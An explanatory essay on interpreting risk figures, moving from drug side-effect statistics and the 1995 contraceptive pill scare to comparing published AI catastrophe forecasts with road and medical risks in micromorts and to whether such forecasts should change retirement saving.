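A trial may find no cases of a serious side effect because the drug is safe or because the trial was too small. If the chance of the side effect is *p* for each patient, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

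The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients has the side effect, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. A drug that harmed 1 in 1,000 patients would have about a 5 percent chance of causing no cases in such a trial, and one that harmed 1 in 10,000 would have a 74 percent chance.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for groups of more than 30 patients, because the approximation is poor in smaller ones. The paper also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects, and for how long. The rule doesn't account for liver damage that nobody tested for, or for a cancer that appears ten years after the trial.

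If a side effect also happens without the drug, researchers need a control group even after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver trouble, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 2.4 cases per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 cases in a group of that size, so they included a control group of similar size that received other treatment.

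Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to regulators. These reports can reveal a danger that was too rare to show up in the trials, but they can't show how common it is, because many cases go unreported. European guidance tells companies not to calculate frequencies from them. Instead, when a side effect appears only after approval, companies apply the rule of three to the number of patients in the earlier trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can exaggerate the risk. If 1,500 patients took part in the trials and none had the side effect, the upper limit is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500, so the leaflet would call it "uncommon" even if it affects one patient in a million.

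The contraceptive pill shows how long it can take to get from a first report to a reliable rate. According to *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism*, doctors reported the first blood clot in a woman on the pill in 1961. A single case proved little, since women who don't take the pill get clots too. Clots are also too rare for ordinary trials to measure the risk reliably. If a new pill raised the risk from 15 to 30 per 100,000 women a year, a one-year trial with 3,000 women would average 0.9 cases instead of 0.45, with a 41 percent chance of finding none. Researchers could see a difference only after hundreds of thousands of women had taken the newer pills.

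### The pill scare of 1995

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained the hormones desogestrel or gestodene, carried about twice the risk of clots in the veins as older "second-generation" pills, which mostly contained levonorgestrel. Such clots can kill if they travel to the lungs.

Accounts of the scare usually put the risk of a clot at about 1 in 7,000 women a year on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The relative risk, one rate divided by the other, is 2, so newspapers could correctly report a 100 percent increase. The absolute increase, one rate minus the other, is 1 in 7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points. A doctor would have to move 7,000 women from a newer pill to an older one to prevent one clot a year. A risk doubles when it rises from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000 and also when it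 rises from 10 to 20 percent, so a woman can't judge from the relative risk alone whether to worry.

Many women stopped taking the pill. *YouTube and the implementation and discontinuation of the oral contraceptive pill* cites studies that found more unintended pregnancies and abortions afterwards in Britain, Norway and New Zealand. England and Wales had about 13,000 more abortions in 1996 than in 1995. The scare may not have caused all of them, but the increase is very large compared with the added danger of the newer pills. If a million women had switched from newer pills to older ones and kept taking them, they would have avoided about 140 clots a year. About 1 or 2 percent of such clots are fatal, so the switch would have saved one to three lives a year.

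The warning was probably right. *A Tale as Old as Time* recounts that four studies had found the higher risk in 1995. By the end of 1998, three major studies without industry money had also found it, while three studies that manufacturers paid for had not. Defenders of the newer pills argued that the comparison was unfair because more of the women on them had only recently started. Women who have taken an older pill for years without a clot, they said, are a selected group, like couples who reach the second year of a contraceptive trial. But later research confirmed a difference. In 2013, the European Medicines Agency reviewed the evidence and estimated the annual risk of a clot at 5 to 7 per 10,000 women on levonorgestrel pills and 9 to 12 per 10,000 on pills with desogestrel or gestodene.

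These rates are about four times as high as the ones people usually quote for 1995, partly because doctors have become better at detecting clots. The ratio has stayed close to 2, but the absolute increase is now closer to 1 in 2,000 than to 1 in 7,000. Writers who retell the scare as a lesson about misleading relative risks often repeat an absolute risk that was much too low.

France had its own scare in December 2012, when a young woman who had a stroke while taking a third-generation pill sued a drug company and the French medicines agency. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* explains that the type of pill affects the risk of clots in the veins but not in the arteries. Most strokes involve the arteries, so her case was poor evidence for the difference in risk that alarmed people. According to *A rise in births following contraceptive failure in France*, the share of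 births that followed a contraceptive failure rose from 7.8 percent in 2010 to 10.0 percent in 2016. The scare may have contributed, but comparing two years can't separate its effect from those of other changes.

### Deciding whether to take the pill

A woman can't decide whether to take the pill from its clot risk alone. She also needs to know what she would do instead. If she stops taking the pill she may become pregnant, and pregnancy also causes clots. For years the British National Formulary, British doctors' reference book for prescribing, gave clot rates of 5 a year per 100,000 women who neither take the pill nor are pregnant, 15 for women on the older pills, 25 for women on the newer ones, and 60 per 100,000 pregnancies. The table combines these rates with the American failure rates for typical use.

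| Choice | Pregnancies in the first year per 100,000 women | Clots per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| No contraception | 85,000 | 52 |
| Newer pill | 7,000 | 27 |
| Older pill | 7,000 | 18 |
| Condoms | 13,000 | 12 |
| Copper IUD | 800 | 5 |

With condoms, for example, the number of clots is 0.13 × 60 + 0.87 × 5, or about 12. The calculation is rough because it treats every pregnancy as carried to term. The clot rates are also old, and anyone deciding today should use newer ones for every group.

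A woman who reacted to the 1995 warning by giving up contraception would have nearly doubled her risk of a clot. But the danger of pregnancy makes the pill the safer choice only when the alternative is no contraception. Women who switched to condoms would have had fewer clots than women on either kind of pill, even counting the clots from the extra pregnancies.

Per 100,000 women, condoms lead to 6 fewer clots and 6,000 more pregnancies than the older pill. On these grounds, condoms are the better choice only for a woman who considers a clot at least 1,000 times as bad as an unintended pregnancy. Some women might, particularly those who would quite like a child. Risks of death can be compared in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A newer pill causes one extra clot per 7,000 women a year, which adds one to three micromorts to each woman's annual risk.

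The choice between the two pills is easier. They prevent pregnancy about equally well, so the older one is better for a new user unless she expects some other benefit from the newer one, as she might if the older pill had given her acne or mood changes. The copper IUD looks best in both columns, but it can cause heavier and more painful periods, and a doctor has to insert it. Sanders and colleagues describe complaints that earlier programs infringed on women's autonomy by promoting IUDs and implants for their effectiveness.

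An average rate can also be badly wrong for a particular woman. If her risk of a clot is ten times the average, a pill that doubles it adds ten times as much risk as it does for the average woman. Doctors therefore look at her medical history before the relative risk. CDC's *Appendices for U.S. Selected Practice Recommendations for Contraceptive Use, 2024* (2024) classifies each method for women with particular medical conditions into four categories, from no restriction to an unacceptable health risk. A woman who has already had a clot may fall into the last category for the combined pill, however small the average risk is.

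A regulator decides for many women at once. If 50 million women took a newer pill, an extra risk of 1 in 7,000 would cause about 7,000 clots a year, which is worth preventing even though each woman could reasonably ignore the extra risk to herself. Because the older pills are a good substitute, a regulator can recommend them to new users without leaving anyone unprotected. In 2013 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits of both kinds still outweighed the risk, so it kept both on the market and asked for clearer information about clots. Regulators also have to consider how people will react to a warning. Based on the table, advice to switch to an older pill prevents 9 clots per 100,000 women who follow it, but causes 25 extra clots per 100,000 who stop using contraception instead.

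## What changes when an AI estimate is set beside a medical one

The pill's failure rate of 7 percent is more than three times the 2 percent chance that LEAP's experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2050. The rates alone don't show which is more dangerous, because the 7 percent is the chance of a pregnancy and the 2 percent is the chance of at least 800 million deaths. The table shows other differences between two medical rates and the main AI estimates.

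| Estimate | Event | Time window | Condition | Who is exposed | Source of the number | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Pregnancy on the pill | First year | Typical use, without stopping | Women who start the pill | Count from national interviews, corrected for unreported abortions | Yes, with new interviews |
| 0.09–0.12% | Clot in a vein | One year | Taking a newer pill | Women on those pills | European regulator's review of patient studies | Yes, with very large studies |
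| 62% | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | None | People anywhere | LEAP's median expert | Once |
| 2% | AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2050 | None | Everyone | LEAP's median expert | Once |
| 21.5% | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, with or without deaths | By 2030 | No additional measures against AI risks | Everyone | Mean of 120 specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | Only if the condition holds |
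| 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None stated | Everyone | Median AI researcher in 2024 (AI Impacts) | No, because it has no deadline |
| More than 10% | Human extinction | A decade | None stated | Everyone | Hubinger's judgment | Only if people survive |

When someone gives a probability without specifying the event or the deadline, other people may supply one. Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going really badly. In the post that launched AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute restated this as a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

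### Risks that strike everyone together

Among 1,000 women who each have a 7 percent chance of becoming pregnant on the pill within a year, about 70 will. The actual number varies by chance. If the pregnancies are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √(1,000 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 8

where *n* is the number of women and *p* is each woman's risk. In about 95 of 100 such groups, the total falls within two standard deviations, or 16, of 70. Among 100,000 women the total would be 7,000, give or take about 160. The margin shrinks from 23 percent of the total to just over 2 percent, so a health service with many patients can plan for a nearly fixed number.

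If each of the world's eight billion people had an independent 0.2 percent chance of dying in an accident by 2050, about 16 million would die, give or take 8,000. LEAP's 2 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity gives the same average, but there is a 98 percent chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen and a 2 percent chance that it kills at least 800 million people.

Many risks are partly shared. Let ρ be the correlation between any two women's outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The standard deviation is then

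√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

If the correlation between women's outcomes, ρ, is only 0.01, the margin for 1,000 women rises from 16 to 53. Women share some of the pill's risk because a faulty batch or a warning like the one in 1995 affects many of them at once. Human extinction would affect everyone, so ρ is 1 in that case.

Two risks can give a person the same chance of dying, but the one shared with everyone else is more likely to also take their family and the services survivors need. Suppose each of four family members has a 0.2 percent chance of dying. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four die is about 1 in 60 billion. If the risk comes from a catastrophe that has a 2 percent chance of happening and kills a random tenth of humanity, the chance is 0.02 × 0.1⁴, or 1 in 500,000. It would be higher still if people who live together tend to die together. Survivors of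 a car crash can count on ambulances, hospitals and insurers, all of which might fail in a catastrophe of that size.

People react more strongly to deaths that come all at once. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an essay on how to communicate risk, compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 in the next decade. Both average 50 deaths a year, but the essay predicts that the public will accept the scattered deaths and reject the danger to the neighborhood. The neighbors have another good reason to object, because each of them has about a 1 percent chance of dying every year, tens of thousands of times the average American's risk from the scattered deaths. An AI catastrophe would also kill many people at once, but the risk would be spread over the whole world.

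### One person's risk and the world's

To convert an AI estimate into micromorts a year, one multiplies the chance of the catastrophe by the share of people it would kill, then divides by the number of years, which is accurate enough for small risks. LEAP's 2 percent chance of a catastrophe with a 10 percent death toll gives each person a 0.2 percent risk of death, or about 80 micromorts a year over the 24 years to 2050. The table compares this with other risks.

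| Risk | Micromorts per person per year |
|---|---|
| Taking a newer pill instead of an older one, at the rates quoted in 1995 | 1–3 |
| Pandemics as severe as Covid-19 | 18–26 |
| AI catastrophe, 2% by 2050 | At least 80 |
| Car crashes in the United States | 106 |
| Road crashes worldwide | At least 125 |
| AI catastrophe if progress is rapid, 5% by 2050 | At least 200 |
| Human extinction from AI, 10% within a decade | 10,500 |

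The American figure comes from an annual risk of 1 in 9,395, which the technology ethics think tank IEET quotes from a 2016 report. The worldwide road and pandemic figures come from HuffPost Greece, which cites more than a million road deaths a year and a 2 to 3 percent annual chance of another pandemic like Covid-19. The pandemic figure is probably too low, because it counts only the seven million deaths that the World Health Organization recorded.

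The 80 micromorts are a minimum, because the catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 18 percent of their chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' ratio was 25 percent, based on their 3 percent chance of extinction. IDM quotes that 3 percent as the tournament's result without saying which group it came from. If between 18 and 25 percent of LEAP's catastrophes were extinctions and the rest killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the risk to each person would be about 220 to 270 micromorts a year. That is more than twice the American road figure, so which of the two risks is larger depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill, which LEAP's 2 percent doesn't specify.

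A person who drives to work already accepts roughly 100 micromorts a year and could reasonably worry little about another 80. Across the world's population, 80 micromorts a year comes to about 670,000 expected deaths a year, or 16 million by 2050. Roads would kill at least 24 million people over the same period, but those deaths are spread over many years, and harvests continue and hospitals and governments keep working. Micromorts also exclude the people who would never be born after an extinction.

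A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is about 10,500 micromorts a year for each person. That is about a hundred times an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, and close to the chance that a 60-year-old American dies of any cause within a year. Someone who believes the estimate can't dismiss the danger to any individual as small.

The Delphi study's 21.5 percent can't be converted to micromorts. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the experts rated each risk by its most severe type of harm, which could be purely financial. The figure could mean zero micromorts a year if the catastrophe is financial, 5 if it kills a million people, or 47,000 if it kills everyone.

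### How far new evidence would move the number

The American failure rate for the pill fell from 9 to 7 percent when researchers used newer interviews, and another survey might move it by a similar amount. LEAP's 2 percent forecast could change by a larger factor within a few years. Its experts gave 1 percent if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid, so by 2031 they may have reason to halve their forecast or more than double it.

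Forecasters can't know in advance which way new evidence will move their estimate. If they expected it to raise the estimate on average, they should raise the estimate now. Suppose a test of AI systems has a 10 percent chance of a result that would raise the forecast to 11 percent, and a 90 percent chance of one that would lower it to 1 percent. The average is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1, so the forecast before the test should be 2 percent.

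New evidence may also fail to bring two people closer together. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group ended at a 20 percent probability of disaster and the skeptics at 0.12 percent. A discovery that is three times as likely in a world headed for disaster as in a safe one triples the odds of disaster. It should move the worried group from 20 to 43 percent and the skeptics from 0.12 to 0.36 percent, which widens the gap in percentage points even though both groups interpret the discovery in the same way. To bring the skeptics up to 20 percent, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the world headed for disaster as in the safe one.

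Two doctors who started with very different guesses about the pill would nearly agree after following the same 1,000 women for a year. No comparable set of cases exists for AI catastrophes.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of an AI disaster can make the disaster more or less likely, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 10 percent if nobody reacts, and that each percentage point in the published forecast prompts precautions that lower the risk by half a percentage point. A forecast of 10 percent would cut the risk to 5 percent, while a forecast of zero would leave it at 10. The only forecast that would equal the resulting risk is about 6.7 percent, since 10 − (0.5 × 6.7) ≈ 6.7.

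If governments respond to a forecast, there may be no single figure that remains accurate once it is published. Suppose governments act only when the forecast is above 5 percent, and their action cuts the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. Any forecast above 5 percent then leads to a risk of 1 percent, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 10 percent. An honest forecaster could still publish both conditional figures, 10 percent without action and 1 percent with it.

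A frightening estimate doesn't always lead people to take precautions. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* argues that people may deny a danger they find unbearable, or do nothing if they think nothing can be done. A high forecast could also speed up the race between AI companies if each one believes the disaster will come from a less careful rival. According to IBTimes, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first".

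People's reactions to a forecast of AI disaster can change the risk for everyone. Medical figures change behavior too, as they did in the pill scare of 1995, but a woman who stops taking the pill changes only her own risk of a clot.

### Who benefits and who takes the risk

A woman on the pill gets most of the benefit, bears most of the risk and can stop taking it, but someone who never uses AI would still be exposed to an AI catastrophe. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Bengio has called the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity". One pull in Russian roulette carries a 17 percent chance of death, about 80 times the minimum personal risk of death by 2050 implied by LEAP's 2 percent forecast. Bengio's comparison fits that forecast better as a complaint about consent than as a measure of the risk, because the companies taking the risk haven't asked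 the people who might die.

The benefits may also be uneven. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expect AI to bring large gains in health and wealth. They doubt that people will be much more satisfied with their lives, and some who expect flat or lower satisfaction think the wealth would not be broadly shared. Still, people who never agreed to AI development could benefit from a drug that AI helped discover, so a fair accounting must include what they would lose if development stopped.

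Patients can usually refuse a drug, and regulators require companies to test it on volunteers before selling it to millions, whereas an AI system that could cause a worldwide disaster might endanger everyone during its first test. Consent is still a matter of degree. The women who took the pill in 1960 agreed to it without knowing it could cause blood clots, pedestrians never agreed to the danger from cars, and no government could get every citizen's agreement to a new technology.

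### Five times likelier than a car crash

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues made a famous comparison of this kind in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. They wrote that if an earlier figure of a 0.1 percent annual chance of human extinction was correct, a typical person's risk of dying in an extinction event was more than five times their risk of dying in a car crash. A 0.1 percent annual chance is 1,000 micromorts a year, or 9.4 times the American road risk, so "more than five times" was cautious.

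The 0.1 percent came from the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government. The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the review, didn't think the welfare of future people mattered less just because it came later, but he gave it less weight because those people might never exist. He assumed a 0.1 percent chance each year that humanity would die out. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.999^100, or 90.5 percent, so people living a hundred years from now count for 90.5 percent as much as people today. The remaining 9.5 percent, the chance of extinction within the century, follows entirely from the annual rate Stern assumed.

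*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* describes how the assumption became an estimate in two steps. The main text of the 2016 report said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance, while a full-page quotation in the same report called the figure an "estimate". The Atlantic then based an article on the comparison. Naharnet's reprint of that article, *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, presents the comparison without the word "if", as a fact about the average American's lifetime.

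Within days, a critic on Tumblr traced the number back to Stern's assumption. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, identifies the critic as a mathematician. The report's authors accepted the main point, published a correction that linked to the critique and got The Atlantic to change its article. The magazine's note then misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction a year, which is ten times too high and would imply a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century.

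Others kept using the claim. In *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, published in Fortune, Geier (2016) repeated the 9.5 percent figure and incorrectly converted a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a crash to 1.2 percent instead of 0.8 percent. Nearly two months after the original article, IEET acknowledged that Stern's number was only an assumption, but replaced it with higher guesses, including a 2008 conference survey's estimate of a 19 percent chance of extinction this century, and repeated the comparison with car crashes.

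Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*, objects that the comparison sets extinction risk over a century against a risk over a shorter human lifetime. He is right, but the effect is small. Over the same 80 years, the extinction risk is 7.7 percent and the other risk is 0.85 percent, a ratio of 9 instead of 11. He then divides the annual extinction risk by about five, partly because lives are shorter than a century and partly because he expects the risk of a rare event to build up over time. Neither adjustment works, because the length of a life doesn't affect the risk in any one year, and a constant risk is the same in the first year as in the hundredth.

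The better objection is that nobody had evidence for the 0.1 percent. Humanity could not have faced that annual risk throughout its 200,000-year history, because its chance of surviving would have been less than 1 in 10⁸⁶. But if the risk began in 1945, the chance of surviving until today would be 92 percent, so humanity's survival neither supports nor rules out a modern risk of 0.1 percent a year.

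History gives some support to a weaker version of the claim. Steinhardt's list contains two catastrophes in about 2,250 years that each killed at least a tenth of humanity. If the Plague of Justinian killed a tenth and the Black Death a quarter, the average risk is about 160 micromorts a year, one and a half times the risk of dying on American roads. But medicine has improved so much since the Black Death that this average may be a poor guide to the risk today.

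### Comparisons that still work

The 7 percent failure rate can't help anyone judge the size of an AI risk, because pregnancies and deaths have no common unit. Deaths from clots can be compared with deaths from AI in micromorts, if the AI forecast includes a deadline and a death toll.

Even then, a ratio is only as reliable as the less reliable of its two estimates. The risk from AI is 0.8 times the American road risk using LEAP's 2 percent, and about 100 times using a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. More accurate crash data wouldn't narrow that range, because it comes from the difference between the AI estimates.

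An asteroid strike resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than the pill does. A large asteroid could kill everyone at once, without anyone's consent, and none has done so in human history. Yet HuffPost Greece reports that NASA has found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth objects over a kilometer wide, and astronomers can calculate their orbits. A risk can therefore sometimes be estimated without past cases, but AI forecasters have no equivalent of the orbits to work from.

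The most useful comparison is with road deaths, and it doesn't require an exact AI estimate. The average American has about a 0.1 percent chance of dying in a car crash in a given decade. Anyone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 0.1 percent must therefore think AI is more likely than a car crash to kill the average American in that time. Hubinger's figure is about a hundred times that threshold. The superforecasters of 2022 were below it, since their 0.38 percent by 2100 averages about 50 micromorts a year, or 0.05 percent per decade.

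## One person's decision: whether to save for a pension

In September 2026 a columnist at The Irish Times asked why anyone should invest in a pension if there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans before the 2030 World Cup. The columnist didn't calculate an answer. For someone 30 years from retirement, a 10 percent risk of extinction is a reason to save a little less, but not to stop saving.

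### What a 10 percent risk costs a saver

Suppose the saver puts away €1,000 today and earns 5 percent a year after inflation. In 30 years the money grows to about €4,320 (1,000 × 1.05³⁰). If there is a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next decade and no danger afterwards, the saver has a 90 percent chance of collecting it, so the expected value is €3,890. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every decade, the chance of collecting falls to 0.9³, or 73 percent, and the expected value to €3,150.

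A constant risk works like an annual fee. If the real return is *r* and the annual risk is *h*, the expected value grows each year by a factor of

(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*)

A risk of 10 percent a decade is about 1.05 percent a year, so the yearly growth factor is 1.05 × 0.9895, or 1.039, and the 5 percent return becomes 3.9 percent. This reduction of 1.1 percentage points is about the annual fee of an expensive investment fund.

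Hubinger's forecast of more than 10 percent was for the next decade, not for 2030. If the whole 10 percent instead fell before the end of 2030 and the danger continued at that rate, only 45 percent of the pension's expected value would remain, and the return would be 2.3 percent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times' columnist that predictions are guesses, and she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, which would lower the return by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

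### Ordinary death and a poor old age

Savers already face a risk of similar size. At recent death rates, about one in seven Americans aged 35 will die before 65, and few people see that as a reason to go without a pension. A 10 percent risk from AI would lower the chance of reaching 65 from about 86 percent to 77 percent, or to 63 percent if the risk were 10 percent in each of three decades.

After an ordinary death, the saver's family may inherit the money, or, in a scheme that pays only survivors, it raises the other members' pensions. If 14 of 100 members die and the other 86 share the whole fund, each survivor gets about 16 percent more. Extinction leaves no heirs or other members to receive the money, so no pension scheme can make up for it in this way.

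The saver also has to consider the risk of reaching 85 without enough money. Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers about their finances, and Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarizes their answers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of extinction over the next century at 99.9 percent unless humanity changes course. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that he still saves as much as he can, because he wouldn't want to be poor in the 0.1 percent of cases where he survives. His case for saving is stronger than the 0.1 percent suggests, because that figure covers a hundred years. If the risk is constant, his estimate implies that humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving the next ten years and a 25 percent chance of surviving the next twenty.

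Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a 15 percent chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades. He saves more than he used to because he fears that AI will make it hard to earn a living. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world that would justify his worry, because households receive AI labor in proportion to their existing wealth. Elon Musk, by contrast, thinks people may not need retirement savings in 10 to 20 years because AI and robots will make everything abundant, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at Wharton, replied that greater wealth doesn't guarantee that everyone gets a share. If Musk is right, people who saved will have given up some spending unnecessarily, but if he is wrong, people who trusted him and didn't save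 could be poor for decades.

One can estimate how much less to save with a simple economic model, in which a 1 percent rise in spending is worth the same to a person whether they are rich or poor. Take someone who would save 10 percent of their income if AI posed no danger. If *s* is their chance of surviving AI until retirement, they should save

*s* / (9 + *s*)

of their income. That is 9.1 percent if *s* is 90 percent, and 7.5 percent if *s* is 73 percent. The model never recommends saving nothing unless death is certain, because it treats having no money at all in old age as infinitely bad.

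Nate Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 percent and stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago. The model's recommended saving rate is 5.3 percent if the risk is exactly 50 percent over the decade and then disappears, and 1.4 percent if the danger continues at that rate for 30 years. His decision therefore depends on what he expects after the first decade and on what other money he has.

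Putting off saving to see whether an AI disaster happens is expensive. If someone pays in the same amount every year for 30 years and earns 5 percent a year, half of the final fund comes from the first ten payments. If no disaster happened, a saver who skipped those payments would retire on half as much, unless they doubled every later payment.

### "65 percent by 2050" with two meanings

The table shows the same calculations for the 65 percent figure, treated first as a forecast of extinction and then as a forecast of an event that kills 50 people.

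| Forecast | Expected value left after 30 years | 5% real return becomes | Saving rate, if 10% without AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 10% in the first decade only | 90% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Extinction, 10% in every decade | 73% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Extinction, 65% by 2050 and no risk afterwards | 35% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| An event with 50 deaths, 65% by 2050 | Almost 100% | 5.0% | 10% |

If the event kills 50 people chosen at random from the whole world, a saver's chance of being one of them is about 4 in a billion. The other way to meet LEAP's definition is to cause $100 billion in damage, which would be less than a thousandth of the value of the world's stock markets.

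A 10 percent chance of extinction is therefore a much better reason to change a pension plan than a 65 percent chance of the smaller event. The effect of disasters between these extremes is harder to work out. If the 65 percent referred to the death of a tenth of humanity, a saver would have a 93.5 percent chance of surviving, but the disaster might bankrupt the companies and governments whose shares and bonds the pension fund holds.

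### Food, work and politics

Only the smaller event matters for emergency supplies, because stored food and water would help after a cyberattack on the power grid but not after extinction. In a warning to his loved ones, Nikola Jurkovic, the researcher behind the 50 percent headline in Deccan Chronicle, named critical infrastructure among the things AI threatens. Even someone who thinks AI is harmless has reason to keep supplies, because governments recommend them for storms and wars as well as cyberattacks. Britain's government recommends nine liters of bottled water and three days of food, according to PJ Media's *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply* (2026).

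The risk of an AI disaster lowers the expected value of a career whose rewards come late, as it does for a pension, but usually not by enough to change the decision. If the chance of dying from AI is 10 percent a decade, it is about 6 percent over six years of training. David Krueger, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, puts the chance of extinction above 50 percent. Dagens PS reports that he turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry, decided not to have children and spends no time planning a pension.

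His choice of work also affects other people, which no pension calculation includes. Suppose a person's work, vote or letter to a politician lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That reduces their own risk of death by only a thousandth of a micromort, which alone would hardly justify the effort. But with eight billion people alive, it saves eight lives on average. As with any precaution, the benefit depends on how much the action lowers the risk, not on how large the risk is. Nobody can measure an effect of one in a billion, though, and some actions may do harm. Véliz worries that frightened people become paralyzed, or hand power to those who promise them safety.

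### Would you board the plane?

Whether a 10 percent risk of death is worth taking depends on the alternative. People who warn about AI often ask whether you would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and almost everyone would refuse, because they would lose little by staying at home. If a trip is worth $1,000 to a passenger who values their life at $10 million, their decision threshold, the risk above which they should stay at home, is 1 in 10,000. The plane's risk is a thousand times higher. But a patient whose disease has a 50 percent chance of killing them should accept an operation with a 10 percent chance of doing so.

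A saver cannot refuse the risk from AI. They are more like a passenger already in the air who wonders whether to cancel their hotel. If the plane has a 90 percent chance of landing safely, the passenger should keep the booking. Deciding whether to board is a better analogy for people who can still choose whether to build the technology, though they would also have to say what the world loses without it.

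The plane example is also frightening, and people's fears of different dangers don't match the numbers of deaths. In a 1987 review of the research, the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that people tended to rate a danger as greater if they dreaded it, and that dread went along with a lack of control and the possibility of many deaths at once. He also described a second group of features of dangers, which included being new, hard to observe and poorly understood. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

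AI has most of these features. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". People think flying is more dangerous than driving, he says, though it isn't. AI causes great concern because people don't understand it or feel in control of it.

This explains why a 10 percent risk from AI can feel larger than the one-in-seven chance of dying before retirement, but it doesn't show that the 10 percent estimate is too high. Hammitt can call the fear of flying exaggerated because investigators have counted plane crashes, but there is no such count for AI disasters.

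People can understate the risk from familiar dangers. Broad and Metz describe the threat of a pandemic wiping out most human life as "low, if not zero". They then cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic within a century. That is almost nine times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI by 2100, though existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction.

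### What interest rates might reveal

If many investors expected extinction, their saving decisions should affect interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them rich. In both cases borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract savings. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is approximately

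real rate = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

where *ρ* measures impatience, *h* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer.

When Chow and colleagues first wrote, real rates on long-term bonds were low, and they concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. His benchmark for transformative AI is economic growth of about 30 percent a year, which would raise the rate by more than 20 percentage points if *γ* is 1. The current rate is therefore good evidence that investors don't expect such growth soon.

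The real interest rate is much weaker evidence about extinction. An extinction risk of 10 percent a decade adds only about one percentage point to the rate, the same amount it takes off a saver's return. Estimates of the US natural rate, the level at which short-term real rates settle once temporary shocks pass, have risen by about that much since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI was the reason by adding up the changes in their four estimates of the natural rate over the three-day periods around major AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI news doesn't seem to explain the rise.

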